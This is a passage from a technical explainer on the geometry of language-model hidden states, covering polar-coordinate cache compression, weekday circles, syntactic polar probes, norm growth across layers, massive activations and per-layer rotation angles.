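The last few angles vary most, but they describe only a tiny part of the vector. They are also unstable when the remaining entries are small. The vectors (10, 0.01, 0.01) and (10, 0.01, −0.01) are only about 0.1 degrees apart, but their azimuths differ by 90 degrees. Longitude is unstable near the North Pole for the same reason. A small change of size $\delta$ can turn the angle $\varphi_k$ by about $\delta/r_k$ radians. If all the remaining entries are zero, the later angles are undefined.

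This happens in ordinary high-dimensional vectors too. A vector with 4,096 entries of typical size 1 has a norm of about 64, but its last two entries have a combined length of about 1.4. A change of length 1 in those two entries can turn the azimuth by 35 degrees while turning the whole vector by less than one degree.

The full coordinate system is therefore of little use for interpreting the individual angles of a hidden state. It is mainly useful for calculations about random directions, where the density has a simple formula.

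Researchers can also train a network to fit the coordinates. *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) does this with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct it. A training penalty pulls the average cosine of each coordinate angle toward a chosen target. Nonzero targets move the vectors away from the near-perpendicular arrangement of random directions. On two image datasets, this improved the trade-off between reconstructing images and generating new ones. The order of the axes is harmless here because it is fixed before the network learns its representation, which isn't the case when someone analyzes a language model after training.

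### Compressing cached activations

Concentration helps compression because numbers that follow a known, narrow distribution can be stored in fewer bits. While a language model generates text, it stores the keys of all earlier tokens and their *values*, the vectors that attention averages. This cache grows with the length of the text. Most methods for storing it at lower precision first rescale each block of numbers and must save the scaling constants at full precision, which can add more than one bit per number.

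*PolarQuant* (Han, Kacham and colleagues, 2025) avoids these constants by storing angles. It first multiplies every cached vector by the same random rotation matrix, which preserves all dot products and makes the distribution of the angles predictable for any original vector.

Unlike the standard spherical system, recursive polar coordinates group a vector's entries into pairs and convert each pair into a radius and an angle. They then pair up the radii and convert those in the same way, and so on. For (3, 4, 5, 12), the first level gives radii 5 and 13 with angles 53.1 and 67.4 degrees. The second level converts the two radii into a radius of 13.9 and an angle of 69.0 degrees. For a vector with 128 entries, reconstructing an entry takes at most 7 sines and cosines, whereas the last entry in the standard system includes a product of 127 sines.

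First-level angles are uniform over the full circle. Angles at higher levels compare the lengths of two equally large groups of entries, so they lie between 0 and 90 degrees and concentrate around 45. At level $\ell$, their density is

$$f(\psi) \propto \sin^{\,2^{\ell-1}-1}(2\psi).$$

This gives standard deviations of about 20, 14 and 10 degrees at levels 2, 3 and 4. Han and colleagues stop at the fourth level, where one radius and 15 angles represent each group of 16 entries. They store the radius in 16 bits, the eight first-level angles in 4 bits each and the other seven in 2 bits each. The 16 entries therefore take 62 bits, or 3.9 bits each instead of 16. This is a compression factor of 4.1, slightly less than the 4.2 in the paper's abstract.

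On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 48.63 with the full cache and 48.37 with the best version of PolarQuant. KIVI, an earlier compression method, scored 46.70. PolarQuant without the random rotation reached 48.11, so the rotation added little accuracy. It helped more with speed, because rotated angles have nearly the same distribution for every input and Han and colleagues could therefore compute the table of rounded angles once in advance. Processing a prompt of 16,384 tokens then took 3.4 seconds, compared with 11.6 when they built a new table for each prompt.

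### One reference direction

Interpretability researchers usually care about a few directions rather than all 4,096 axes. Suppose a unit vector $u$ represents some property of a text, for example the average difference between hidden states for polite and rude sentences. We can write any hidden state as

$$h = r\,(\cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; w),$$

where $r$ is the norm, $\theta$ the angle to $u$, and $w$ a unit vector perpendicular to $u$. This amounts to making $u$ the first axis and leaving the rest of the direction as a vector instead of breaking it up into further angles. For $h$ = (2, −1, 2) and $u$ = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the dot product is 2.8. The angle is therefore arccos(2.8/3), or 21.0 degrees, and the remainder has length 1.08.

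These quantities do not depend on the order of the other axes. An experimenter can also change $\theta$ while keeping $r$ and $w$ fixed, as some steering methods do. If $h$ points exactly along $u$ or $-u$, the remainder is zero and $w$ is undefined.

Even when the angle between a hidden state and $u$ would almost never occur by chance, the component along $u$ can be only a small part of the hidden state. At 85 degrees, that component accounts for less than 1 percent of the squared norm.

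### Radius and phase in a plane

Some properties need two directions. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let $a = h\cdot u$ and $b = h\cdot v$ be the components of a hidden state along them. In the plane of $u$ and $v$, the hidden state has the radius and *phase*

$$A = \sqrt{a^2+b^2}, \qquad \phi = \operatorname{atan2}(b, a).$$

This radius measures the part of the hidden state that lies in the plane, not its full norm. In 4,096 dimensions, a random plane contains on average 2/4,096, or about 0.05 percent, of a vector's squared length.

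The phase is undefined when $A$ is zero, that is, when the hidden state is perpendicular to the plane. Chachamovits (2026), in *Phase Structure in Rotary Attention*, states this condition and adds that the phase depends on the orientation of the two axes. Rotating both axes within the plane shifts all phases by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. Replacing $v$ by $-v$ reverses the sign of every phase, so the meaning of the sign is a convention. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), a study of how earlier conversation affects language models, chooses the sign so that a counterclockwise turn indicates that the phenomenon it measures is present.

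Phase also depends on the choice of center. The points (11, 0), (10, 1), (9, 0) and (10, −1) lie on a circle around (10, 0), and their phases measured from that center are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If they are measured from the origin instead, the phases are 0, 5.7, 0 and −5.7 degrees, so the opposite points (11, 0) and (9, 0) have the same phase.

### Weekdays and months on a circle

The best-known phases in language models represent days and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found them with sparse autoencoders, which learn to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors with high cosine similarity and reconstructed the hidden states from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from one group placed the days of the week in order around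 a circle, and those from other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, days and months also formed circles.

These circles appear in the second and third principal components, the directions of second- and third-greatest variation. The first component is an "intensity" that also sets the radius of the circle, so Engels and colleagues suggest that a cone describes the whole arrangement better.

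Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" tested whether models use the weekday and month circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a circle in the hidden states doesn't prove that the model can calculate with it.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the five directions of greatest variation to a circle on which the seven days are spaced 51.4 degrees apart. At the token for the day, they replaced the day's point on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In early layers, this shifted the logits toward the new answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. They also tried points at many radii and angles, and concluded that Mistral encodes the day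 in the angle.

It is less clear whether the space between two days means anything. Engels and colleagues observed that "very late on Monday" moves the representation toward Tuesday, which suggests a continuous circle of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with explicit clock times. The time of day turned the phase by at most 6.3 degrees, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. In sentences that end just before a time, they then moved the hidden state up to halfway toward the next day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same length outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

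Even when prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", most representations stayed near the phase of one of the two days rather than falling between them. When both days were equally likely, the radius was 21 to 27 percent smaller than when the prompt specified one day. In this experiment, the phase shows which day the model represents, and the radius reflects how definitely the text specifies that day.

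In natural text, the center of the weekday circle moves with the context. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim took excerpts that end in a weekday and replaced that weekday with each of the other six. The preceding text shifted all seven representations together and hardly rotated them. Subtracting each excerpt's average over the seven days reduced the scatter within each weekday from 0.65 to 0.23 circle radii. A phase measured around one fixed center would therefore depend on this shared shift as well as on the day.

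Overall, the evidence favors seven separate states arranged in a circle. But weekdays are already a discrete concept, and Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim leave continuous concepts such as color for future work.

### The Polar Probe

Distances and angles can also describe relations between words. In dependency grammar, a sentence is a tree in which each link joins two words and has a direction and a type, such as subject or object. The Structural Probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, looks for this tree in hidden states by learning a matrix $B$ such that the squared distance $\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2$ approximates the number of links between words $i$ and $j$. Distance has no direction, so the probe cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat".

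Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, add angles to solve this problem. For each pair of linked words, their *Polar Probe* takes the difference $s = h_i - h_j$ and multiplies it by $B$. Training pushes the results for two links of the same type toward the same direction, and those for links of different types toward a right angle. The angular loss for two links $s$ and $s'$ is

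$$\big(\cos(Bs, Bs') - y\big)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the types match and 0 otherwise. The full objective adds ten times the average angular loss to the average error in tree distance.

After training, the prototype for each link type is the average of $Bs$ over all links of that type. The probe assigns a new link the type whose prototype has the largest absolute cosine with the link's $Bs$. The sign of that cosine shows which of the two words is the head, the word on which the other depends.

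Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on hidden states from Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large, an older model that reads text in both directions. They took the sentences from the English Web Treebank, a collection of blogs, emails, reviews and other web texts with hand-annotated dependency trees. They used 11,827 sentences for training, 1,851 for validation and 1,869 for testing.

The table shows how well angles at layer 16 distinguish same-type pairs of links from different-type pairs. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen same-type pair has a higher cosine than a different-type pair, so 50 percent is chance.

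| Space in which the angle is measured | Score |
|---|---|
| Polar Probe | 95% |
| Original hidden states | 80% |
| Structural Probe | 74% |
| Polar Probe on a model with random weights | 50% |

The Structural Probe is a weak comparison because it is trained without type labels. The original hidden states are a better comparison, and they already do well. Diego-Simón and colleagues suspect that nouns, verbs and other word classes form clusters, which would partly reveal the type. The result for random weights shows that the probe cannot produce the pattern from just any set of vectors.

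The Polar Probe is about as good as the Structural Probe at detecting whether two words are linked. On a stricter measure, which requires the correct pair of words, direction and type of link, it scored 70.2 percent for BERT-large, 62.9 for Llama-2 and 60.6 for Mistral. Across Llama-2's layers, its score on this measure was around 90 percent higher than the Structural Probe's. The best results came from a matrix $B$ that reduces the hidden states from 4,096 dimensions to 128.

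The probe measures angles between *differences* of hidden states after multiplying them by $B$, which is trained to produce these angles. Despite the probe's name, these are not the polar coordinates of the hidden states themselves. A linear map can change angles a great deal. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but shrinking the second axis tenfold reduces the angle to 5.7 degrees, and stretching it tenfold increases it to 84.3 degrees. The results therefore show that a linear map can extract information about syntax from hidden states, but not that links of different types are perpendicular in the residual stream or that the model itself uses these angles.

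In a follow-up study, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested both probes on the treebank and on 80,000 artificial sentences to see where they fail. The probes were less accurate when the linked words were farther apart or deeper in the tree. For links ten levels deep, they were about as accurate as distances between the original hidden states. Word predictability had little effect on accuracy.

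The Polar Probe had particular trouble with nearby nouns. In sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", it often linked the verb to "cat" as well as "mouse". It made more mistakes when the two nouns agreed in number and when the verb had the wrong form. Most links in the training sentences join neighboring words, so the probes may have learned to favor short distances. The models may also encode syntax in a way that no linear map can fully recover, or they may not represent every tree correctly.

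Overall, both probes still found links far more accurately than the original hidden states did. As more words separated subject and verb, the Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the Structural Probe's, possibly because learning types and directions made it less dependent on word distance. The accuracy score in the follow-up ignores the type and direction of each link, so it measures errors in the probe's distances but not whether its angles also become less reliable in long and deeply nested sentences.

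## How the norm grows from layer to layer

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the norm of a typical hidden state grows by about 4.5 percent per layer. Two interpretability researchers measured this in 2023 by running dozens of short texts through the model and recording the norm after every layer, at every position except the first, where the norm changes differently. The growth rate hardly changed from layer 5 to layer 41, so the norm grows by a factor of $1.045^{36}$, or about 4.9, over these 36 layers.

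In most of the other models tested, from the GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, the norm also grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. In GPT-2 small and its distilled version, however, the growth rate increased with depth. In some GPT-Neo and Pythia models, the norm fell in the last layers.

### Square-root, linear and exponential growth

With $\Delta_\ell$ for the update of layer $\ell$, the norms before and after it satisfy

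$$\|h_\ell\|^2 = \|h_{\ell-1}\|^2 + 2\,h_{\ell-1}\cdot\Delta_\ell + \|\Delta_\ell\|^2 .$$

The last term is never negative, so the norm can fall only if the update points far enough against the hidden state for the middle term to outweigh the last term. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes this as a geometric bias toward growth.

How fast the norm grows depends on the lengths and directions of the updates. If they all have the same length and independent directions, the middle term averages zero, so the squared norm rises on average by the same amount at every layer, and the norm grows as the square root of depth. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives this law for pre-norm transformers. If equally long updates all point the same way, the norm grows linearly. Exponential growth requires updates that lengthen in proportion to the hidden state. The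 table compares the three cases, ignoring the length of the initial embedding in the first two.

| Updates | Growth from layer 5 to 6 | From layer 40 to 41 | From layer 5 to 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length, independent directions | 9.5% | 1.2% | 2.9-fold |
| Equal length, same direction | 20% | 2.5% | 8.2-fold |
| Length proportional to the norm | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.9-fold |

The steady growth rate is better evidence of which law holds than the total factor of 4.9. Equally long updates with partly aligned directions could also produce that factor, but any sum of equally long updates must eventually grow more slowly in percentage terms.

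In a pre-norm model, normalization gives every sublayer an input of the same length, so updates get longer with depth only if later layers amplify their inputs more.

To raise the norm of a hidden state by 4.5 percent, an update that points exactly along it must be 4.5 percent as long as the hidden state, while a perpendicular update must be 30 percent as long. The sublayer outputs in GPT-2 XL are too short to explain the growth if they are perpendicular to the hidden state, so they must point partly along it.

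### Exponential growth appears during training

*Peri-LN* tracks pre-norm and post-norm models with 1.5 billion parameters from initialization through 6.3 billion training tokens. It measures the variance of a hidden state's entries, which equals $\|h\|^2/d$ if their mean is zero. In the untrained pre-norm model, the variance grew linearly with depth, so the norm grew roughly as the square root of depth. During training, the growth became exponential. In the post-norm model, the variance stayed roughly constant.

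The same change appears in a much broader comparison. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, ran 1,200 benchmark prompts through more than 30 open models. For each token they calculated the growth rate at every layer,

$$\alpha_\ell = \ln\frac{\|h_\ell\|}{\|h_{\ell-1}\|},$$

and divided the variance of these rates by the square of their mean. The result is zero if the norm grows by the same percentage at every layer. Most trained models had low values. In untrained models, the hidden states instead moved by steps of roughly equal length. At checkpoints from one training run, the norm's profile changed from a curve that flattens with depth to one that steepens, especially between layers 5 and 20.

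Evidence on newer open models is less direct. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports exponential growth in Llama-3.2-1B, from a mean norm of 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. That would be 16 percent per layer, but Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers, so either the model's name or the layer number must be wrong. The paper also derives exponential growth from the alignment of updates with the hidden state, but alignment alone gives linear growth, as the table shows.

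### Where the longer updates come from

Researchers considered two possible sources of the norm growth in GPT-2 XL. The weights of later layers might produce longer outputs from any input. Or later hidden states might lengthen the outputs because they differ in some way that normalization preserves, such as the number of separate features they contain. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers measured what the layers do to inputs that don't depend on depth.

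Each of the 25 attention heads transforms the vectors it collects with a matrix. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries, indicates how much the matrix stretches a random input. For the attention heads, this norm grew with depth at about the same rate as the actual attention outputs. For random input vectors, all normalized in the same way, the MLP outputs also grew at the model's own rate, at least from layer 30 to layer 43.

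Both results trace the growth to the weights, but they don't fully explain it, because random inputs gave much longer MLP outputs than real hidden states did and activated about four times as many neurons. None of the MLP matrices grew at 4.5 percent per layer either, but the share of active neurons grew exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20. Later layers may therefore produce longer outputs partly because they use more of their neurons.

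These measurements treated the learned gain of each normalization layer as part of the next matrix, so they could not separate the effects of the two. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that the gain is probably responsible for most of the growth. To overwrite the hidden state, a layer has to produce an output about as long as the hidden state itself. Training usually penalizes large weights, but a larger gain can also lengthen the output.

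*LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examined the gains of 16 open models from nine families. In Llama-2-7B, the gain before the MLP rises almost steadily from layer to layer, and about 99 percent of its entries follow nearly the same curve. The rest deviate strongly and change the gain vector's direction. The gains of GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 8B, both from 2025, also change systematically with depth. But the gains of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B show no clear pattern, and neither do the gains before attention in any of the pre-norm models. These are measurements of gains, so they don't establish how fast the hidden states of the newer models grow.

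### Why would training favor growth?

The 2023 analysis of GPT-2 XL suggests that normalization makes old content hard to delete but easy to outweigh. To remove a vector $v$ from the residual stream, a layer would have to add exactly $-v$, but it receives only a normalized copy of the hidden state, without its original norm. If $v$ is a fifth as long as the hidden state, its length is 10 when the norm is 50 and 20 when the norm is 100. Adding an opposite vector of length 10 would delete all of $v$ in the first case but only half of it in the second.

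Longer updates avoid this problem. If the norm grows by 4.5 percent per layer, the length of any old vector relative to the whole hidden state halves in about 16 layers, even if no layer deletes any of that vector.

The first position in GPT-2 XL fits this explanation. It always holds the same special token, which has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its hidden state at each layer is always the same. The model can therefore learn exactly how much to subtract, and the norm at this position does fall after layer 35. The falling norms in some EleutherAI models fit less well, because they occur at ordinary positions. Those models may be able to predict the norm well enough to delete content. But these declines all occur in the last two layers, so they may instead be related to the unembedding.

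Norms grow in the OPT and GPT-Neo models even though these were trained with a *weight decay* of 0.1, a penalty on large weights. Many training programs exempt the gains from weight decay, which allows longer updates without penalty, so the growth may not show that longer updates are useful enough to justify one. The experiments show that the weights cause the growth, but they leave open whether it serves to outweigh old content.

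Srivastava and Kanan propose that the growth reflects a "depth-positional encoding", in which the size and direction of each gain vector identify its layer. A simpler reading is that the gains rise because later layers need longer outputs to affect a longer hidden state. A regular pattern in the gains fits both accounts.

Aubry and colleagues start from the similarity between layers and approximate each layer by a matrix, so that $h_\ell \approx (I + A)\,h_{\ell-1}$. If $A$ is the same at every layer and the hidden state points along one of its eigenvectors, with eigenvalue $s$, the norm grows by a factor of $1+s$ at each layer. An eigenvalue of 0.045 would reproduce GPT-2 XL's growth rate.

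Aubry and colleagues estimate $A$ by calculating each layer's *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the hidden state changes the layer's update. During training, the leading directions of these matrices become aligned across layers, which they call *transformer block coupling*. Models with stronger coupling score higher on benchmarks.

Coupling is a well-supported finding about how layers respond to small changes, but the calculation linking it to norm growth does not show that it causes the growth. The calculation replaces the update with the Jacobian times the hidden state. Stretching a hidden state does not change the attention sublayer's output, so for attention this product is zero, even when the sublayer's actual update is not.

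### What growth costs the deep layers

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song et al., 2025) reports that deep layers in Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models are much less effective than expected. It attributes this to pre-norm, because the larger a hidden state's norm is, the less a change of a given size affects the next sublayer's input.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) restates the mathematical argument. It assumes that the vectors and parameters are independent and normally distributed around zero, and that the variance of the hidden states grows exponentially. Under these assumptions, very deep layers approach the identity mapping, so they pass on their input almost unchanged. The paper also compares trained pre-norm models of the same width but different depths. The deeper models end with a higher variance and use their layers less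 effectively.

Exponential growth doesn't fit well with the assumption of independent random weights of equal size, which makes the variance grow linearly. Exponential growth requires later layers to produce longer updates, and these compensate for the longer hidden states. A growing norm therefore weakens a deep layer only if the layer's updates don't grow in proportion. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP outputs grow in step with the residual stream for most of the depth, so a late MLP changes the stream by about the same proportion as an earlier one. The attention outputs fall behind from about layer 30.

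Layers can match the size of their updates to the growing norm only on average. *Scaling Adaptive Depth* points out that normalization removes the length of each token's hidden state from a layer's input. If a layer has learned to produce updates of length 30, they are the right size for a typical token, but have too little effect on a token with an unusually large norm and too much on one with a small norm.

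Sun and colleagues propose *LayerNorm Scaling*, which multiplies the normalized copy at layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. At layer 25, this divides the sublayer's input by 5. Tests of the method have produced mixed results. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) used three measures of how much models rely on their later layers and found no improvement over ordinary pre-norm. In Srivastava and Kanan's experiments, LayerNorm Scaling improved the predictions, but the model learned gains that largely canceled the prescribed reduction.

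Another remedy is to normalize each sublayer's output as well as its input, the design that *Peri-LN* is named after. If every normalized output has the same variance and is uncorrelated with the hidden state, the hidden state's variance grows linearly with depth. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves that even if the outputs are correlated with the hidden state, the variance grows at most quadratically. Pre-norm has no corresponding bound. The learned gain after the output normalization can still increase with depth, and Srivastava and Kanan find that it does in Gemma 2.

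*Peri-LN* compares normalization placements in models with 400 million to 3.2 billion parameters, each trained on 30 billion tokens with five random seeds. At 1.5 billion parameters, models with output normalization averaged 56.6 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for pre-norm and 45.5 for post-norm. They also trained more stably. The improvement may not come from smaller hidden states, because the design also limits the gradients.

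Srivastava and Kanan's method, LayerRoPE, improves training while increasing the norm of the hidden states. It replaces each layer's separate gain vectors with shared ones, scaled and rotated according to a learned function of depth. It also applies such gains to the sublayer outputs. The table gives their results for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 107 billion tokens. Perplexity measures prediction error on the LAMBADA word-prediction test, so lower is better.

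| Method | Average accuracy on eight tasks | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 48.0% | 21.0 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 50.9% | 16.7 |
| Input and output normalization | 51.6% | 15.7 |
| LayerRoPE | 52.6% | 14.0 |

In separate runs at the same size, the LayerRoPE model's final variance was 4 times that of pre-norm and 14 times that of LayerNorm Scaling. Both LayerRoPE, which increases the norm, and methods that restrain it outperform ordinary pre-norm, which is strong evidence that a large norm is not harmful in itself. Srivastava and Kanan conclude that performance depends instead on whether each layer can adjust the scale of its input and output to its depth.

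They also trained models with up to 512 layers. Pre-norm stopped improving after 256 layers, and the two restraining methods got worse beyond 96, while LayerRoPE improved with almost every increase in depth. These models had only 128 entries per hidden state, far fewer than a normal language model has. LayerRoPE also did best in their largest test, at 6.7 billion parameters, but that test used only 11.7 billion training tokens and a learning rate they had not tuned for each method.

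### Tokens with exceptional norms

A few tokens have much larger norms than their neighbors, usually because of one or two enormous entries. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call these entries *massive activations* and find some that are 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama-2-7B, they are entries 1415 and 2533 at the first token and at the first period or line break. Their values barely change from text to text.

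One such entry can determine a token's direction as well as its norm. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries of typical size 0.1, so its norm is 6.4. If one entry rises to 1,000, the vector points within 0.4 degrees of that entry's axis. RMSNorm turns the large entry into 64 and the others into values around 0.006, so the next sublayer receives nearly the same vector whatever the other entries were.

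Attention weights always add up to 1, so a head must attend to something. A token with a massive activation is useful here because it has a nearly fixed key, which queries can learn to match, and a nearly fixed value. Sun, Chen and colleagues show that attention concentrates on these tokens, making them *attention sinks*, and that their values act as a constant bias in the attention output.

Massive activations can arise in a single MLP. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that one entry of that MLP's input, at a fixed position in each model, controls them. When this entry rises far enough in some models, or falls far enough in others, the MLP's output approaches a quadratic function of its input. Doubling a large input then makes the output's norm about four times as large. The output is a mixture of a few columns of the MLP's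 second matrix, which already have the shape of massive activations.

The norm at these positions can rise abruptly, stay on a plateau and fall near the last layer. In one 12-layer model with 125 million parameters, the largest entry reached a plateau of about 600 in layers 5 to 8 and then declined. To remove such an entry, a later layer has to add a nearly opposite vector, which is possible because massive activations are so constant.

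It is less clear why massive activations develop in training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes their growth to weight decay, even though weight decay penalizes large weights. It argues that a large entry has almost no effect on the model's prediction, because the next layer depends mostly on direction, but has a substantial effect on the gradients. The effect on the prediction is that small only once the entry dominates the vector. In the example, raising the entry from 1,000 to 2,000 turns the vector by less than 0.2 degrees, but raising it from 0.1 to 1,000 turns it by almost 90 degrees.

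Output normalization does not reliably prevent massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes activations in Gemma 3 that exceed the float16 maximum of about 65,500 and cause infinite values. These activations came from the output normalization layers themselves.

Tokens with exceptionally large norms can badly distort the average norm. If 99 tokens have a norm of 100 and the first token has a norm of 7,000, the average is 169. If the norms of the 99 ordinary tokens then rise to 150 while the first token's falls to 1,000, the average drops to 158.5. A plot of the averages would show a decline, even though the norm grew by half for every token but the first.

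Massive activations can also keep the norm nearly constant while the other entries vary widely. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that norms stay within a narrow range in seven models, but notes that massive activations can dominate the norm and contribute little to its variation. If one entry stays at 1,000, increasing the norm of the other entries from 5 to 50 raises the full norm by only about 0.1 percent.

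The GPT-2 XL analysis and Srivastava and Kanan's variance measurements both leave out the first position for this reason. Leaving it out is not quite enough in a model like Llama-2-7B, where the first period or line break can also have massive activations. The median norm across tokens is a safer summary because a few extreme values barely affect it.

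## How far each layer turns the hidden state

An update can lengthen a hidden state, turn it, or do both. To separate these effects, we split the update into a part of length $a$ along the hidden state (negative if it points backward) and a part of length $b$ at right angles to it. If the state has norm $r$ before the update, then afterward it has a component $r+a$ in its old direction and a component $b$ across it. The new norm $r'$ and the turn $\theta$ are therefore

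$$r' = \sqrt{(r+a)^2+b^2}, \qquad \theta = \operatorname{atan2}(b,\; r+a).$$

All the updates in this table have length 45:

| Norm before | Part along ($a$) | Part across ($b$) | Norm after | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 0 | 145 | 0° |
| 100 | 27 | 36 | 132 | 15.8° |
| 100 | 0 | 45 | 110 | 24.2° |
| 100 | −27 | 36 | 81 | 26.3° |
| 400 | 0 | 45 | 402.5 | 6.4° |

An update of length 45 perpendicular to the hidden state turns a state of norm 100 by 24 degrees, but a state of norm 400 by only 6. If an update's length $s$ is less than the state's norm $r$, it can turn the state by at most $\arcsin(s/r)$, which is 26.7 degrees for $s = 45$ and $r = 100$. To turn a state by 90 degrees, a layer needs an update at least as long as the state.

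The formula also relates turning to norm growth. The norm of the hidden state in GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5 percent per layer. If the updates were perpendicular to the hidden state, the cosine of each turn would be 1/1.045, giving an angle of 17 degrees. The updates in GPT-2 XL point partly along the hidden state, so its layers must turn the state by less than 17 degrees.

For small turns, He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, derive the approximation

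$$1-\cos\theta \approx \frac{b^2}{2r^2}.$$

Cosine similarity makes small updates look smaller than they are, because at small angles its drop from 1 is proportional to the square of the angle. For example, if an update is perpendicular to the hidden state and a tenth as long, the cosine similarity between the old and new states is still 0.995.

### Most middle layers turn the state by similar amounts

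Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured these turns in the 24-layer model Pythia-410m. They ran 4,800 web documents (about two million tokens) through it and calculated the angle between consecutive hidden states at each position. The first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90 degrees, so their updates must have been at least about as long as the state. The layers in between turned most tokens by smaller, fairly even amounts.

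To see whether some tokens behave differently, Liu and colleagues treated each token's 24 angles as a vector and plotted these vectors along their two directions of greatest variation. They found two clusters and compared them with two artificial profiles. The larger cluster, with 99.6 percent of tokens, lay near a profile in which the hidden state turns by 0.45 radians (26 degrees) in every middle layer. The other 0.4 percent lay near a profile in which the hidden state stops turning after the seventh layer and turns again only in the last. The tokens they checked in this small cluster were the first tokens of documents. First tokens often have exceptionally large norms, so an ordinary update would barely turn them.

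A turn of 26 degrees requires an update at least 43 percent as long as the hidden state. If the update is perpendicular to the hidden state, it also lengthens the state by 11 percent, which would compound to a tenfold increase over 22 layers. Liu and colleagues report that the norm changes little in the middle layers, so the updates there probably point partly against the hidden state, unlike those in GPT-2 XL.

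In Pythia models, the average turn in the middle layers is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, while the first and last layers turn the state by large angles whatever the model's depth. The deeper Pythia models are mostly also wider, so depth may not be the only cause. Qwen2.5 models show a similar pattern. Meta's OPT models differ somewhat, because their last layer does not turn the state by a large angle on average and the two clusters lie close together. In OPT-13b, the smaller cluster contains 1.3 percent of tokens.

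### What do the extra layers do?

Liu and colleagues consider three hypotheses about how a model uses its depth. Under *compositional assembly*, each layer builds a more abstract representation from the previous layer's, for example syntax first and meaning later. Simple tokens should then stop changing early, and a deeper model should have the same early layers as a shallower one, with new layers on top. Under *procedural assembly*, each layer moves the hidden state one step along a smooth path, so more layers allow shorter and more accurate steps. Under *ensemble averaging*, many layers estimate roughly the same change, each with its own error, and the errors partly cancel when the model adds the updates.

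Hardly any tokens stop turning early, and the turns shrink as models get deeper. Both findings count against compositional assembly for most layers.

The other two hypotheses predict different angles between successive updates. On a smooth path, the angle should be small. For example, if a state moves around a circle in steps of 26 degrees, successive updates are 26 degrees apart. In the Pythia models, the angles are typically large. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign of averaging, but not a conclusive one, because they did not know how large the angles would be in a trained network that does follow a smooth path.

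They therefore trained small networks on a task with a known solution. A "teacher" network with 128 MLP layers and no attention converted random 32-dimensional vectors into probabilities for 128 outputs, and "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to reproduce these probabilities. The teacher's hidden states followed a smooth path when all its layers had the same weights, but something like a random walk when each layer had its own random weights. A shallower student can't copy that random walk step by step.

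The two kinds of teacher lead to different losses. Suppose a student with $\ell$ layers averages, so that each layer contributes an error proportional to $1/\ell$. Independent errors add up like the square root of their number, and the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the total error. On a smooth path, the error of each step is smaller, proportional to $1/\ell^2$. This gives

$$\text{averaging: } \left(\sqrt{\ell}\cdot\frac{1}{\ell}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{\ell}, \qquad \text{smooth path: } \left(\sqrt{\ell}\cdot\frac{1}{\ell^2}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{\ell^3}.$$

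The experiments agreed with both predictions. With random teacher weights, the loss fell roughly as $1/\ell$. With shared weights, the exponent approached 3 once the students had trained long enough. The students of random-weight teachers also resembled language models in that their layers turned the state by even amounts, the turns shrank in inverse proportion to depth, and successive updates were nearly perpendicular.

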